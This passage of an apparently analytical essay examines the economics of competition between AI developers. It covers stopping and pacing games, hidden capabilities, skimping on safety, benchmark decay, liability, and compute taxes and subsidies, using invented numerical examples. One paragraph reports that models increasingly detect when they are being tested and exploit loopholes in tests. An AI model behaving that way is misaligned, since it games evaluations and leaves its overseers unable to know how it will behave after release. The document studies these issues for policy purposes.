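They differ when the firms compete for market share. Suppose a firm's market grows by 4 percent with each level it advances, and advancing also wins it enough customers to make its total gain per level 0.10 again when the firms are tied. A firm at level 7.5 whose rival is at zero already has 71 percent of the customers. It has fewer left to win, so its gain per level is only 0.075, which equals the hazard. The race then ends between 7.5 and 10, either with both firms stopping at 10 or with one stopping early and the other going further but staying below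 10.

If one owner controlled both firms and kept them at the same level, it would count a gain of only 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 per level and stop at level 4. The other 0.06 is business stealing. The chance of a disaster is 8 percent by level 4 and 39 percent by level 10. Expected long-run profit is 1.08 times its original value if the firms stop at level 4, but only 0.90 times if they stop at level 10, which is worse than never starting.

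### Adding users and outsiders

Level 4 is a joint-profit benchmark. For a planner who also counts users and the public, the gain is the growth in the technology's total value to firms and users, and the loss includes harm to outsiders, who have no stake in the technology. If a disaster costs outsiders *m* times as much as it costs firms and users, the planner stops when

growth in value per level = hazard × (1 + *m*)

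| Whose gains and losses count | Growth in value per level | *m* | Best level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two firms | 0.04 | 0 | 4 |
| Firms and users | 0.12 | 0 | 12 |
| Firms, users and outsiders | 0.12 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Firms, users and outsiders | 0.12 | 2 | 4 |
| Firms, users and outsiders | 0.12 | 5 | 2 |

These growth rates and values of *m* are invented. Competition stops at level 10 in every row, which is too early in the second row, exactly right in the third and too late in the others. Users' gains raise the best level only if they grow faster than profits. If users' gains also grew by 0.04 per level, the best level for firms and users together would still be 4, because the value at risk would rise in the same proportion as the value gained.

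### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm may not learn immediately that a rival has stopped training larger models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before it finds out. During the delay, the firm that stopped first falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still making progress.

If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. With a constant hazard *λ*, a discount rate *r*, a gain *α* from own progress and a loss *β* from the rival's, this happens when the average delay exceeds

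(*λ* − *α* + *β*) / (*r* × *α*)

At a hazard of 0.12 and a discount rate of 5 percent, the limit in the example is 0.08 / 0.005 = 16 years. A higher hazard raises the limit because it makes racing forever less attractive. Even with longer delays, there are still other equilibria in which both firms stop.

With shorter delays, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium at that hazard, but each firm would rather stop second. If news takes a month on average, stopping second instead of first is worth about 1.3 percent of a firm's value, while each month in which both keep racing lowers their value by about 0.7 percent. So neither firm has reason to wait long for the other to stop, and the expected overshoot past level 10 shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

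### Trust

So far, each firm has known that its rival will stop when stopping is in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. This type could represent a company convinced that the danger is imaginary.

They illustrate this with a far more dangerous technology. The hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year, and each firm would stop at once if it knew the other would. With an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on the probability each firm gives to its rival being willing to stop:

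| Probability that the rival is willing | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may all stop at once, or may all race forever |
| Above 17% | Willing firms may stop at once, and the chance that two of them race forever has an upper limit |

At a probability of 50 percent, that upper limit is about 4 percent.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can at first make restraint harder. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 1 in 12 chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive on average, willing firms can agree on a date and both stop without waiting for proof, because waiting would prolong the danger for years. As news gets faster, waiting prolongs the danger less, until each firm would rather see its rival stop first. Then neither stops, because each is waiting for the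 other.

A firm benefits from stopping first, in the hope that a willing rival will notice and follow, only if the delay in noticing is less than about seven months. Even with no delay, two willing firms at this level of trust have up to a 30 percent chance of racing forever.

Firms need more trust when the danger is smaller. With an average delay of one year, a firm in this illustration will stop first if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. In the earlier example, with a hazard of 0.12, that chance must be at least 26 percent.

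### What the heads of laboratories have said

In January 2026 the heads of two leading AI laboratories spoke about slowing down at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

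A firm at level 6 and a firm at level 12 could both truthfully say that they prefer a joint stop to a joint race, but only the firm at level 12 would keep to an agreement to stop if nobody enforced it.

Amodei distinguished between rival companies and rival countries. In a World Economic Forum session with Hassabis, he blamed the pace of AI development on "geopolitical adversaries" building the same technology, with whom it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to the forum's machine-made transcript. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out". Fudenberg and Koh introduce a model of competing firms by quoting his remark about enforceable agreements, although he was talking about countries.

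Such statements are easy to make, and executives have reasons to appear careful. A company's behavior after a rival has visibly slowed down would be better evidence of which situation it is in.

### Danger that outlasts the race

In the stopping model, the danger ends when both firms stop. Systems that already exist may instead remain dangerous, and Fudenberg and Koh show that this changes the condition for stopping. Firms then face the present hazard whether they advance or not, so the cost of advancing is only the hazard that the next level adds:

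proportional gain in profit from advancing ≤ increase in hazard / (*r* + hazard)

Suppose advancing to the next level adds one percentage point to the yearly hazard, and the discount rate is 5 percent. If the hazard is already 5 percent, advancing destroys about 10 percent of the firm's remaining value. If it is already 15 percent, advancing destroys only about 5 percent, because the firm has less left to lose. If advancing no longer raises the hazard, the hazard gives firms no reason to stop, even if it is high.

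The stopping model also makes every stop permanent. If firms could start again, they could punish a rival that broke an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh expect that this threat could support stopping below level 10, although it could also sustain races beyond that level.

### Firms that can change speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, studies firms that can slow down, pause and start again at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate whatever the firms do. There is a hazard only while the more advanced firm is above this threshold, so the hazard continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

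Suppose full speed is one level a year, the threshold rises by half a level a year, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. The effects on profit are the same as before. Racing means always going at full speed. Firms that start together at the threshold can instead pace, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

Two firms that pace instead of racing each give up half a level of progress a year, which lowers each firm's profit growth by 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.02. If the hazard is below 2 percent, both prefer to race. A leader whose rival always races gives up more by slowing down, 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, but avoids the danger until the rival catches up. If the hazard is above 5 percent, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival keeps racing.

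With a discount rate of 5 percent, each firm's value in years of current profit is:

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which can be an equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50 | 33 | Racing |
| 3% | 25 | 33 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 14 | 33 | Pacing |

At 3 percent, both firms would be a third better off if they both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down if the other is determined to race. Each can make pacing last by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up.

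When the risk of disaster is 1 percent a year, the firms have no reason to want an agreement to pace, even though the chance of a disaster within 50 years is 39 percent and one is certain eventually. In the model, the firms accept this because they discount distant profits and count only their own losses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that firms that also counted the public's losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

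Whether rivals stop also depends on where they start. With a hazard of 3 percent, two evenly matched firms will pause to let safety catch up only if they are less than 3.2 levels above the threshold. Beyond that, the pause would last more than 6.4 years, and both firms do better by continuing to race. An agreement that would have worked early in the race may therefore fail later, once safety is too far behind.

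Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms don't have to slow down as much. If the threshold rises by 0.8 levels a year, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.8 percent instead of 2 percent, and racing stops being an equilibrium once the hazard exceeds 2 percent instead of 5 percent. But if the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

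Cooperation between the firms can also be unsafe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that when profits grow quickly and the hazard is moderate, firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. The 3 percent case meets the conditions for this. Firms that stop competing may therefore agree to share the profits of a dangerous technology instead of keeping it safe.

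### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so rivals may see progress only after a delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this delay as a fixed lag, after which a new model becomes visible and starts to affect profits and danger. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead during the lag, which it keeps even if its rival then races at full speed.

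In the example with a threshold rising by half a level a year, a two-year lag lets the firm get one level ahead before its rival notices. The longest lag that still allows pacing depends on the hazard:

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
| --- | --- |
| Below 2% | None |
| 2.1% | 1.1 years |
| 3% | 11.8 years |
| 5% or more | Any |

A delay of a few months would matter only at values just above 2 percent. But real AI companies may move much faster than the firms in the example. Amodei said in the World Economic Forum transcript that Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025. If every yearly rate in the example, including the hazard and the discount rate, were ten times as high, the 11.8 years would shrink to 14 months.

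If there is any lag, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, however high the hazard. This result uses a weaker definition of equilibrium than the result for visible capabilities, so the two are not directly comparable. Firms that want to pace can shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal work, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests.

### More firms, unequal firms and costs

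Both models have only two firms, although Fudenberg and Koh say that the upper limit on the race also holds with more firms if each one sees when any other stops. In the stopping example, adding a third firm with the same effect on its rivals would leave that limit at level 10. But each firm would then gain 0.10 from its own progress and lose 0.12 from the progress of the other two, so their joint profit would be highest if none of them started.

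Trust also becomes harder to maintain as the number of rivals grows. If each rival has an independent 80 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all are willing falls from 80 percent with one rival to 41 percent with four.

The firms are also identical in both models. If one firm in the stopping example gained 0.20 per level instead of 0.10, it would continue to level 20 even if the other stopped, so the more cautious firm could not make the technology safer by stopping at level 10. How far development goes may therefore depend more on the most eager developer than on the average one.

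Development is free in both models, which makes racing look more attractive than it is. At a 5 percent discount rate, a year's profit is 5 percent of a firm's value. If each level cost that much, the gain from advancing would fall from 0.10 to 0.05, and competition would stop at level 5 instead of 10. The expense of training runs may therefore restrain companies even when they ignore the danger to others, unless investors cover it in the hope of much larger profits.

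The assumption that safety advances by itself is harder to defend. If researchers need the newest models for their work, holding back development also slows safety progress. If the threshold rises by only 0.2 levels a year when firms pace, they give up 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 in profit growth, and a hazard of 3 percent would no longer justify pacing. A firm could also raise the threshold faster by spending more on safety research, but its rival would share the benefit.

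## Too much speed and too little safety work

A developer that releases a better model early can keep the customers it wins. If it spends the same money on research into controlling AI systems, much of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public. A race can therefore lead developers to spend too much on speed and too little on safety, and neither problem can be seen from total spending alone.

Suppose a developer can spend 10 on each of three projects, with these invented values:

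| Project, each costing 10 | Developer's gain | Profit taken from rivals | Gain to others | Private net value | Social net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing the next model sooner | 16 | 12 | 3 | +6 | −3 |
| Testing that makes the product more reliable | 14 | 4 | 6 | +4 | +6 |
| Research on preventing loss of control | 4 | 0 | 30 | −6 | +24 |

The developer spends 20 on the early release and the testing, and society gains 3. A planner would spend the same 20 on the testing and the research, and society would gain 30. If a regulator limited the developer's spending to 10, the developer would drop the testing and keep the early release, so society would lose 3.

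### Skimping on safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman first made the formal argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

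A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. If *e* is 0, nobody minds who wins and every team chooses full safety. If *e* is 1, losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster.

For example, suppose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and *e* is 0.5. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/*n*. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, which averages 1/(*n* + 1).

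| Teams | Chance of disaster if capabilities are unknown | Average chance if capabilities are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

*Racing to the precipice* reports the same pattern, in which more teams, enmity or information about capabilities can raise the danger. More information can do this because closely matched teams learn that a small cut in safety will decide the race. The danger is greatest when risk-taking matters more than skill. In the example, two teams that didn't know either team's capability would choose full safety if capabilities ranged from 0 to 1.

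In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, firms find restraint easier when they can quickly see that a rival has slowed down. An outside evaluator might therefore do more good by confirming that a developer has paused than by publishing how close it is to the leader.

Ord doubts that teams would end up with very little safety, according to the machine-written abstract of his unpublished note *AI races*. They would have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or agreeing to publish safety research. In the example with two teams and unknown capabilities, racing is worth 0.375 to each team, while drawing lots and letting the winner proceed with full safety would be worth 0.75. But the loser of the draw would have to stay out, so the teams would need some way to enforce the result.

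### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

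When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

An invented example with similar assumptions shows how this can happen. Finishing first without a catastrophe is worth 1 to a firm. Every firm loses 1 if there is a catastrophe, and the probability of one is half the share of resources that the winner put into speed. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. If all the resources went into speed, AGI would arrive after 15 months on average.

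| Firms sharing the pool | Share spent on speed | Average time to AGI | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value to each firm when AGI arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 5.0 years | 12.5% | +0.75 |
| 2 | 43% | 2.9 years | 22% | +0.18 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.5 years | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 55% | 2.3 years | 28% | −0.13 |
| 10 | 59% | 2.1 years | 30% | −0.23 |

The switch comes at three firms. With five, a firm expects to gain 0.45 if it finishes first and to lose 0.28 if a rival does. Since a rival wins four times out of five, each firm loses on average. Dropping out would not help, because the firm would give up its chance of the prize and still face the danger from the other four.

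UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about AI while building it. It may also explain why they ask for regulation, since an industry-wide rule would reduce the pressure on them to cut safety.

With two firms in the example, AGI is still a good bet for them, but a 22 percent chance of catastrophe could make it a terrible bet for everyone else.

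### When more resources make AGI safer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider giving each firm more resources while keeping the number of firms the same. AGI then always arrives sooner, and it becomes safer below the critical size but more dangerous above it.

Suppose each firm in the example starts with enough resources to reach AGI in 25 years on average if it works alone and spends everything on speed, and that every firm's resources then grow tenfold.

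| Firms | Average time to AGI, before | After | Chance of catastrophe, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 26 years | 2.9 years | 24.0% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 17 years | 1.7 years | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 9.4 years | 0.9 years | 26.5% | 28.2% |

When two firms compete, each expects to gain from being in the race. Extra resources bring the likely reward sooner, so a firm gives up less by proceeding carefully. With five firms, more resources mean that a rival may cause a catastrophe sooner, which gives each firm more reason to try to win the race.

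More computing power can therefore go with either more or less safety, depending on how many firms are racing. The changes in risk in this example are small, and their size depends on how speed is linked to danger.

### Can extra rivals make firms more careful?

A model by one of the same economists gives the opposite result. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each firm decides how much to let its AI do independently. More independence makes the AI a stronger competitor, but beyond some unknown level it causes a catastrophe for everyone.

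The danger depends only on the choice of the least cautious firm. Any firm that is more cautious loses business without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all firms choose the same level of caution. The firm that values winning most determines how high that level can be. If all its rivals choose maximum recklessness, a firm does best to match them, so maximum recklessness is always one possible outcome.

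When there are many rivals, going slightly further than the others does little to improve a firm's chance of winning. Polborn measures how strongly the firm is tempted to do so by

(*N* − 1) × π / (*N* × (*N* + π))

where *N* is the number of firms and π is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe. The temptation also rises with how decisive a technical advantage is. If that advantage is decisive enough, all firms become as reckless as possible, even for a trivial prize.

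When π is 0.5, the formula gives a temptation of 0.100 for two firms, 0.095 for three and 0.073 for five. Polborn concludes that two competitors are the worst case. But by this formula, that holds only if the value of winning is no greater than the loss from a catastrophe. When π is 3, the temptation is 0.30 for two firms and 0.33 for three.

The disagreement with *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* arises because Polborn's model has no race against time. All firms finish together, and an extra firm at the same level adds no danger. In a race against time, an extra firm makes it more likely that someone else will finish first. Polborn's model fits better when several companies sell similar systems than when the first to finish takes the whole market.

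### Releasing now or testing first

Competition can also make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, studies two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it for one period first. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the whole market. The owner of an unsafe product pays liability and then withdraws it. If one firm releases a safe product first and the other follows, the early firm keeps more than half of the market.

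Suppose each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, the liability is 1, and testing finds every unsafe product. An immediate release loses 0.10 on average for the whole market (0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10). Firms maximising their joint profit would test first. But if both products are safe, the firm that released first has a larger share of the market in the next period.

| First firm's later share of the market | Do the products share the same flaws? | Chance that both are safe | Expected gain from going first | Outcome |
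| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | Yes | 45% | 0.135 | Both release now |
| 80% | No | 20% | 0.061 | Both release now, or both test |
| 60% | No | 20% | 0.020 | Both test |

If the gain from going first is above 0.10, a firm releases now whatever its rival does. If the gain is between 0.05 and 0.10, the firm releases now only if it expects its rival to, since two firms that release together split the expected loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". Similar products make such a race more likely because they are more often safe at the same time, which is when a firm gains from an early lead.

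Poor tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose the products share the same flaws and have a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, but testing finds only three quarters of unsafe products. The first firm keeps 60 percent of the market. Each firm's expected profit is then:

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm tests first | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Firm releases now | 0.04 | 0.10 |

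Each firm would rather wait and learn from the other's release, so both wait and earn 0.07. Both would earn 0.10 if they released now.

Choi and colleagues find that when liability equals profit and both periods count equally, firms may release too early if the chance of an unsafe product is relatively low. As that chance rises, they may instead wait too long, and above about 73 percent they wait whether they compete or cooperate.

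"Too long" here means too long to maximize the firms' joint profit. If an unsafe product would do enormous harm to outsiders, society is better off if both firms test first, so waiting to learn from a rival may be good for everyone else. In that case, a race to the bottom is bad for both the firms and society.

Even a firm with no rivals may act too early or too late. Choi and colleagues find that its timing is right when the share of the harm it bears equals its share of the benefits. If users gain 2 for every 1 of profit, the firm should pay for a third of the damage. Making it pay for all the damage would lead it to wait too long.

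The model takes the quality of testing as given and leaves out spending on safety, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. It can therefore explain a premature release but not a shortage of safety research.

### Who pays for safety research?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives several reasons for a shortage of safety work in frontier AI. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which has an interest in whether insurance is the remedy, but the reasons do not depend on that.

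Safety research has large upfront costs and benefits many companies. A technique that costs 30 to develop and saves each of five developers 10 is worth 50 in total, but no single developer would pay 30 to save 10. If a catastrophe at any one developer would ruin all five, a developer that already has the technique wants its rivals to use it. Companies may therefore share safety findings more willingly than capability findings and still do too little safety research.

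A developer also cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $200 billion could cause $1 trillion of damage, and $1 billion of research would lower the chance of this by 0.2 percentage points. The research would save society $2 billion on average but the company only $0.4 billion, so the company would not pay for it.

AI companies also partly share a reputation. Trout compares a serious AI accident with the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. If an accident at one of five AI companies cost each of them $10 billion in lost trust, the company at fault would bear only a fifth of the industry's loss.

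Overconfidence can lead companies to release models too early even when they try to be careful. Suppose the true risk of a new model is 10 percent, and five developers estimate it at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 percent. If each would release the model when its own estimate is below 5 percent, the developer with the lowest estimate will release it, even though the average estimate is correct.

### Tests that wear out

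Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and the tests they rely on may also be in short supply. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a model's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise / validity

Validity is how well a benchmark's questions separate the best models from one another. Questions that all or none of the leading models can answer don't help. Useful questions are close to the limit of what models can do, so a fixed benchmark loses validity as models improve. For example, models exceeded human performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within eighteen months of its introduction. Questions also lose their value when they leak into training data.

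Replacing benchmarks becomes more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that are hard enough. The organisation that pays for a new benchmark receives only part of the value it creates for buyers, regulators and other researchers. Suppose spending *I* on a benchmark creates 20√*I* of value for society. A planner would spend 100, but a producer that captured 30 percent of the value would spend only 9.

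That underinvestment follows from the assumption that producers capture less than the full value. Esposito and Zhang do not measure the share they capture. Their model covers benchmarks in general, so it applies to capability tests as well as safety tests.

Poor tests weaken the incentive to improve whatever they measure. Suppose true differences in safety between developers vary as much as the noise in a test. A buyer who sees a model score 10 points above average should then expect it to be about 5 points safer than average. If the test's validity halves, the noise doubles, and the buyer should expect only 2 points. A developer that really has made its model 10 points safer then gets less than half as much credit for the improvement as before, while buyers can still easily see when it released the model.

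Publishing a benchmark's questions lets everyone inspect it but also makes it easier for developers to train for it. Esposito and Zhang therefore distinguish openness about the questions, which lowers validity, from openness about the procedure for writing and scoring them, which supports validity.

### Choosing the wrong problems

Companies can choose the wrong research even when no catastrophe is possible. Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani, in *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), find that competition sends too many researchers to the most valuable problems. Each researcher considers their own chance of solving a problem but ignores that their work on it lowers everyone else's.

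Suppose eleven teams can work on problem A, worth 120, or problem B, worth 30. If *n* teams work on a problem, the chance that one solves it is *n* / (*n* + 2), and each is equally likely to get the reward. Ten teams choose A and one chooses B, since every team then expects 10. Moving two teams from A to B would lower the expected value of work on A from 100 to 96 but raise the expected value of work on B from 10 to 18.

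If B is a safety problem, it gets too little work in this example, even though the team that solves it receives the solution's full value to society. Doubling both rewards would not change which problem any of the eleven teams works on.

In *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus find that companies also race towards easy projects and neglect work whose value they cannot fully capture. A developer might pursue a quick improvement that its rivals are about to make anyway, instead of a slower project that would open a new field. General rewards such as patents or prizes may not correct this and can make it worse.

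These theories describe research in general and do not measure what AI developers neglect. They also do not imply that safety research always gets too little effort. If solving a safety problem became the easiest route to a large market, too many companies might work on it at once.

### When safety pays

Much safety work does improve products. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on people's judgments of good answers. Evaluators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had not received this training. The researchers wanted models to follow users' intentions, and training them to do so also made them easier to sell.

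Esposito and Zhang give similar commercial reasons for making AI reliable. They report that Nvidia's chief executive thinks reliability decides whether businesses adopt AI, and that Anthropic's chief executive has said current systems are not reliable enough to work fully autonomously when the stakes are high. A developer that solved this problem could sell AI for more valuable work.

Trout accepts that markets and liability do much to encourage care when a product harms its buyers or when the possible damage is small. If an AI assistant deletes a company's files, the company can sue, switch to another supplier and warn others. But a bank that buys an AI system has little reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop the same model from helping a stranger make a weapon. If such harm were large enough, liability could not fully discourage it either, because the developer could go bankrupt before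 paying for all the damage.

Recent evidence suggests that some companies guard against harm to strangers. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans that year for managing the risks of more capable models. The companies may have acted out of fear of lawsuits or regulation, concern for their reputations, or a sincere wish to prevent harm.

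But most of these measures are voluntary, and a published plan does not show how much a company spends carrying it out. Bengio and colleagues report that testing has also become harder, because models now more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company could therefore run more tests than before and still know less about how its model will behave after release.

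A safety researcher has also described pressure inside Anthropic, a company known for its commitment to safety. Choi and colleagues quote the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who left in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressures "to set aside what matters most". This is one person's account, and he does not say in the quoted passage that competition caused those pressures.

Safety work that makes a model more useful may also speed up the race. Suppose better training halves the rate at which an AI agent makes costly mistakes, and customers respond by giving it three times as much work. They then suffer 50 percent more mistakes, though they may still be better off because the agent does more for them. The developer earns more and can pay for its next model sooner. It can also truthfully report spending more on safety, even if none of the money goes to research on preventing loss of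 control.

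## Policies that could align private with social value

A government that pays AI companies to spend more on "safety" may pay for product improvements they would have made anyway, or for a faster race. A policy works better when it targets the particular gain or loss that developers ignore.

| What developers ignore | Policy that fits | What the payment or limit should depend on |
| --- | --- | --- |
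| Pollution, grid strain and other external costs (*e*) | Charges | The harm done at that place and time |
| Users' gains and knowledge spillovers (*u* and *k*) | Research subsidies and prizes | Findings that others can use |
| Harm to others (*d*) | Liability | The size and probability of the harm |
| Profit taken from rivals (*b*) and danger shared with them | A common speed limit | The dangerous research of every developer |

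A charge on computing power should equal the cost that one more unit imposes on others. In the earlier example, four developers had 25 units each, and each ignored 4.5 of the cost of adding another, including 1.5 for delay to the other three. A developer that owned 50 of the 100 units should pay only 1 for delay, because it bears half of the total delay cost of 2. One that owned 10 should pay 1.8.

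The charge should also apply to the harm rather than the chips. Suppose a company can power its data centre with clean electricity at 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, or with dirty electricity at 8 cents, which causes another 12 cents of damage. A 12-cent pollution charge raises the price of dirty electricity to 20 cents, so the company switches to clean. A tax on its chips leaves dirty electricity 3 cents cheaper, so the company has no reason to switch.

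A government that offers a prize pays only for success, but the prize can be too large. In the earlier example of parallel projects, a prize of 100 attracted nine projects when three were the right number. A prize of 40 would attract exactly three.

In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), Michael Kremer proposed another way to pay for spillovers. The government holds an auction to find out what a patent is worth, pays the inventor more than that, and lets everyone use the invention. It sells a few patents to the highest bidder so that companies bid seriously. This would be harder in AI, where developers often keep their methods secret and a bidder cannot judge a method without seeing it.

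Liability fails when the damage exceeds what the developer owns. As a partial remedy, Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a type of failure usually does little harm, but one time in 100 it would do $1 trillion of damage. A court could add $10 billion to the damages for each minor accident, so that the developer pays for the risk while it is still solvent. In the United States, a federal task force is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

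### One price for computing power

Chips are easy to count, which makes a single tax or subsidy on computing power tempting. It cannot correct wedges that point in opposite directions. Suppose a developer is considering three projects, each of which needs 10 units of computing power:

| Project | Private net value | Wedge | Social net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rushing out a near-copy of a rival's model | +4 | −9 | −5 |
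| Serving more customers | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Developing and publishing a method for controlling AI agents | −3 | +15 | +12 |

Society gains most, 15, if only the last two go ahead.

| Policy | Projects that go ahead | Value to society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Near-copy, customers | −2 |
| Tax of 0.5 per unit | None | 0 |
| Subsidy of 0.5 per unit | All three | +10 |
| Charge of 9 for the near-copy, grant of 15 for the published method | Customers, published method | +15 |

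Any tax high enough to stop the near-copy also stops the developer from serving more customers, and no tax will lead the developer to start the research. A subsidy large enough to start the research also pays for the near-copy. Only a separate tax or subsidy for each project can make it worth the same to the developer as to society. But a regulator must then tell the projects apart, which is hard because they all run on the same chips.

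### When dearer computing power makes developers safer

A government that cares only about reducing danger might want to make computing power more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study when this would reduce the danger. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which improves their odds of winning a contest, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely.

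If a developer spends *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, then

performance is proportional to *X*ₚ^β

safety is proportional to *X*ₛ^α / performance^θ

Here α and β measure how much safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ measures how much harder a better system is to make safe. When two developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α/β

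When the price of computing power rises, developers buy less of it for both safety work and capability. Doing less safety work adds danger, but they also build weaker systems, which are easier to make safe. The second effect is larger when θ is high.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. Two developers each start with an 80 percent chance of not causing a disaster, and a price rise makes both halve their spending on each purpose.

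| θ | Change in each developer's safety | Chance of no disaster before | Chance of no disaster after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −16% | 64% | 59% |
| 1 | None | 64% | 64% |
| 1.5 | +19% | 64% | 68% |

This result is theoretical, and Jensen and colleagues obtained it by computing equilibria for chosen values. They point out that researchers have studied how safety improves with computing power far less than how performance does. A government therefore does not know which row of the table applies to it.

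They also consider subsidies for a single developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster almost impossible in the model, because the rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. If better systems are much harder to make safe, helping a weaker developer catch up makes both developers less careful. Subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often makes a disaster more likely.

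The result for large subsidies depends on the assumption that performance determines who wins but not how much the winner gets. A real company with nearly free computing power might use it to build far more capable systems sooner.

Later work suggests that the number of developers matters too. The reasoning of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that a tax that left each firm with fewer resources would reduce the danger only in a race with many developers, though it would delay AGI however many there were.

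Taxes and subsidies can also target unsafe behaviour directly. Jensen and colleagues summarise a 2021 model by Han and colleagues in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes, if excessive, can suppress useful innovation.

### Speed limits, publication and safety requirements

Gan compares several policies in the scenario where three developers race and the probability of a catastrophe is 75 percent:

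| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75% |
| Every developer spends 10% of its computing power on safety | 67.5% |
| One developer slows to the pace of the common rule | 57% |
| Every developer spends 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 6% |
| All developers publish all capability findings at once | 6% |

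In the ideal case, publication works as well as a common rule because no developer can get ahead. If one developer does more research, all three advance together, so its odds of winning the prize stay the same. Its research also speeds up the whole industry and adds to everyone's danger in the same proportion, so it faces the same trade-off as the industry.

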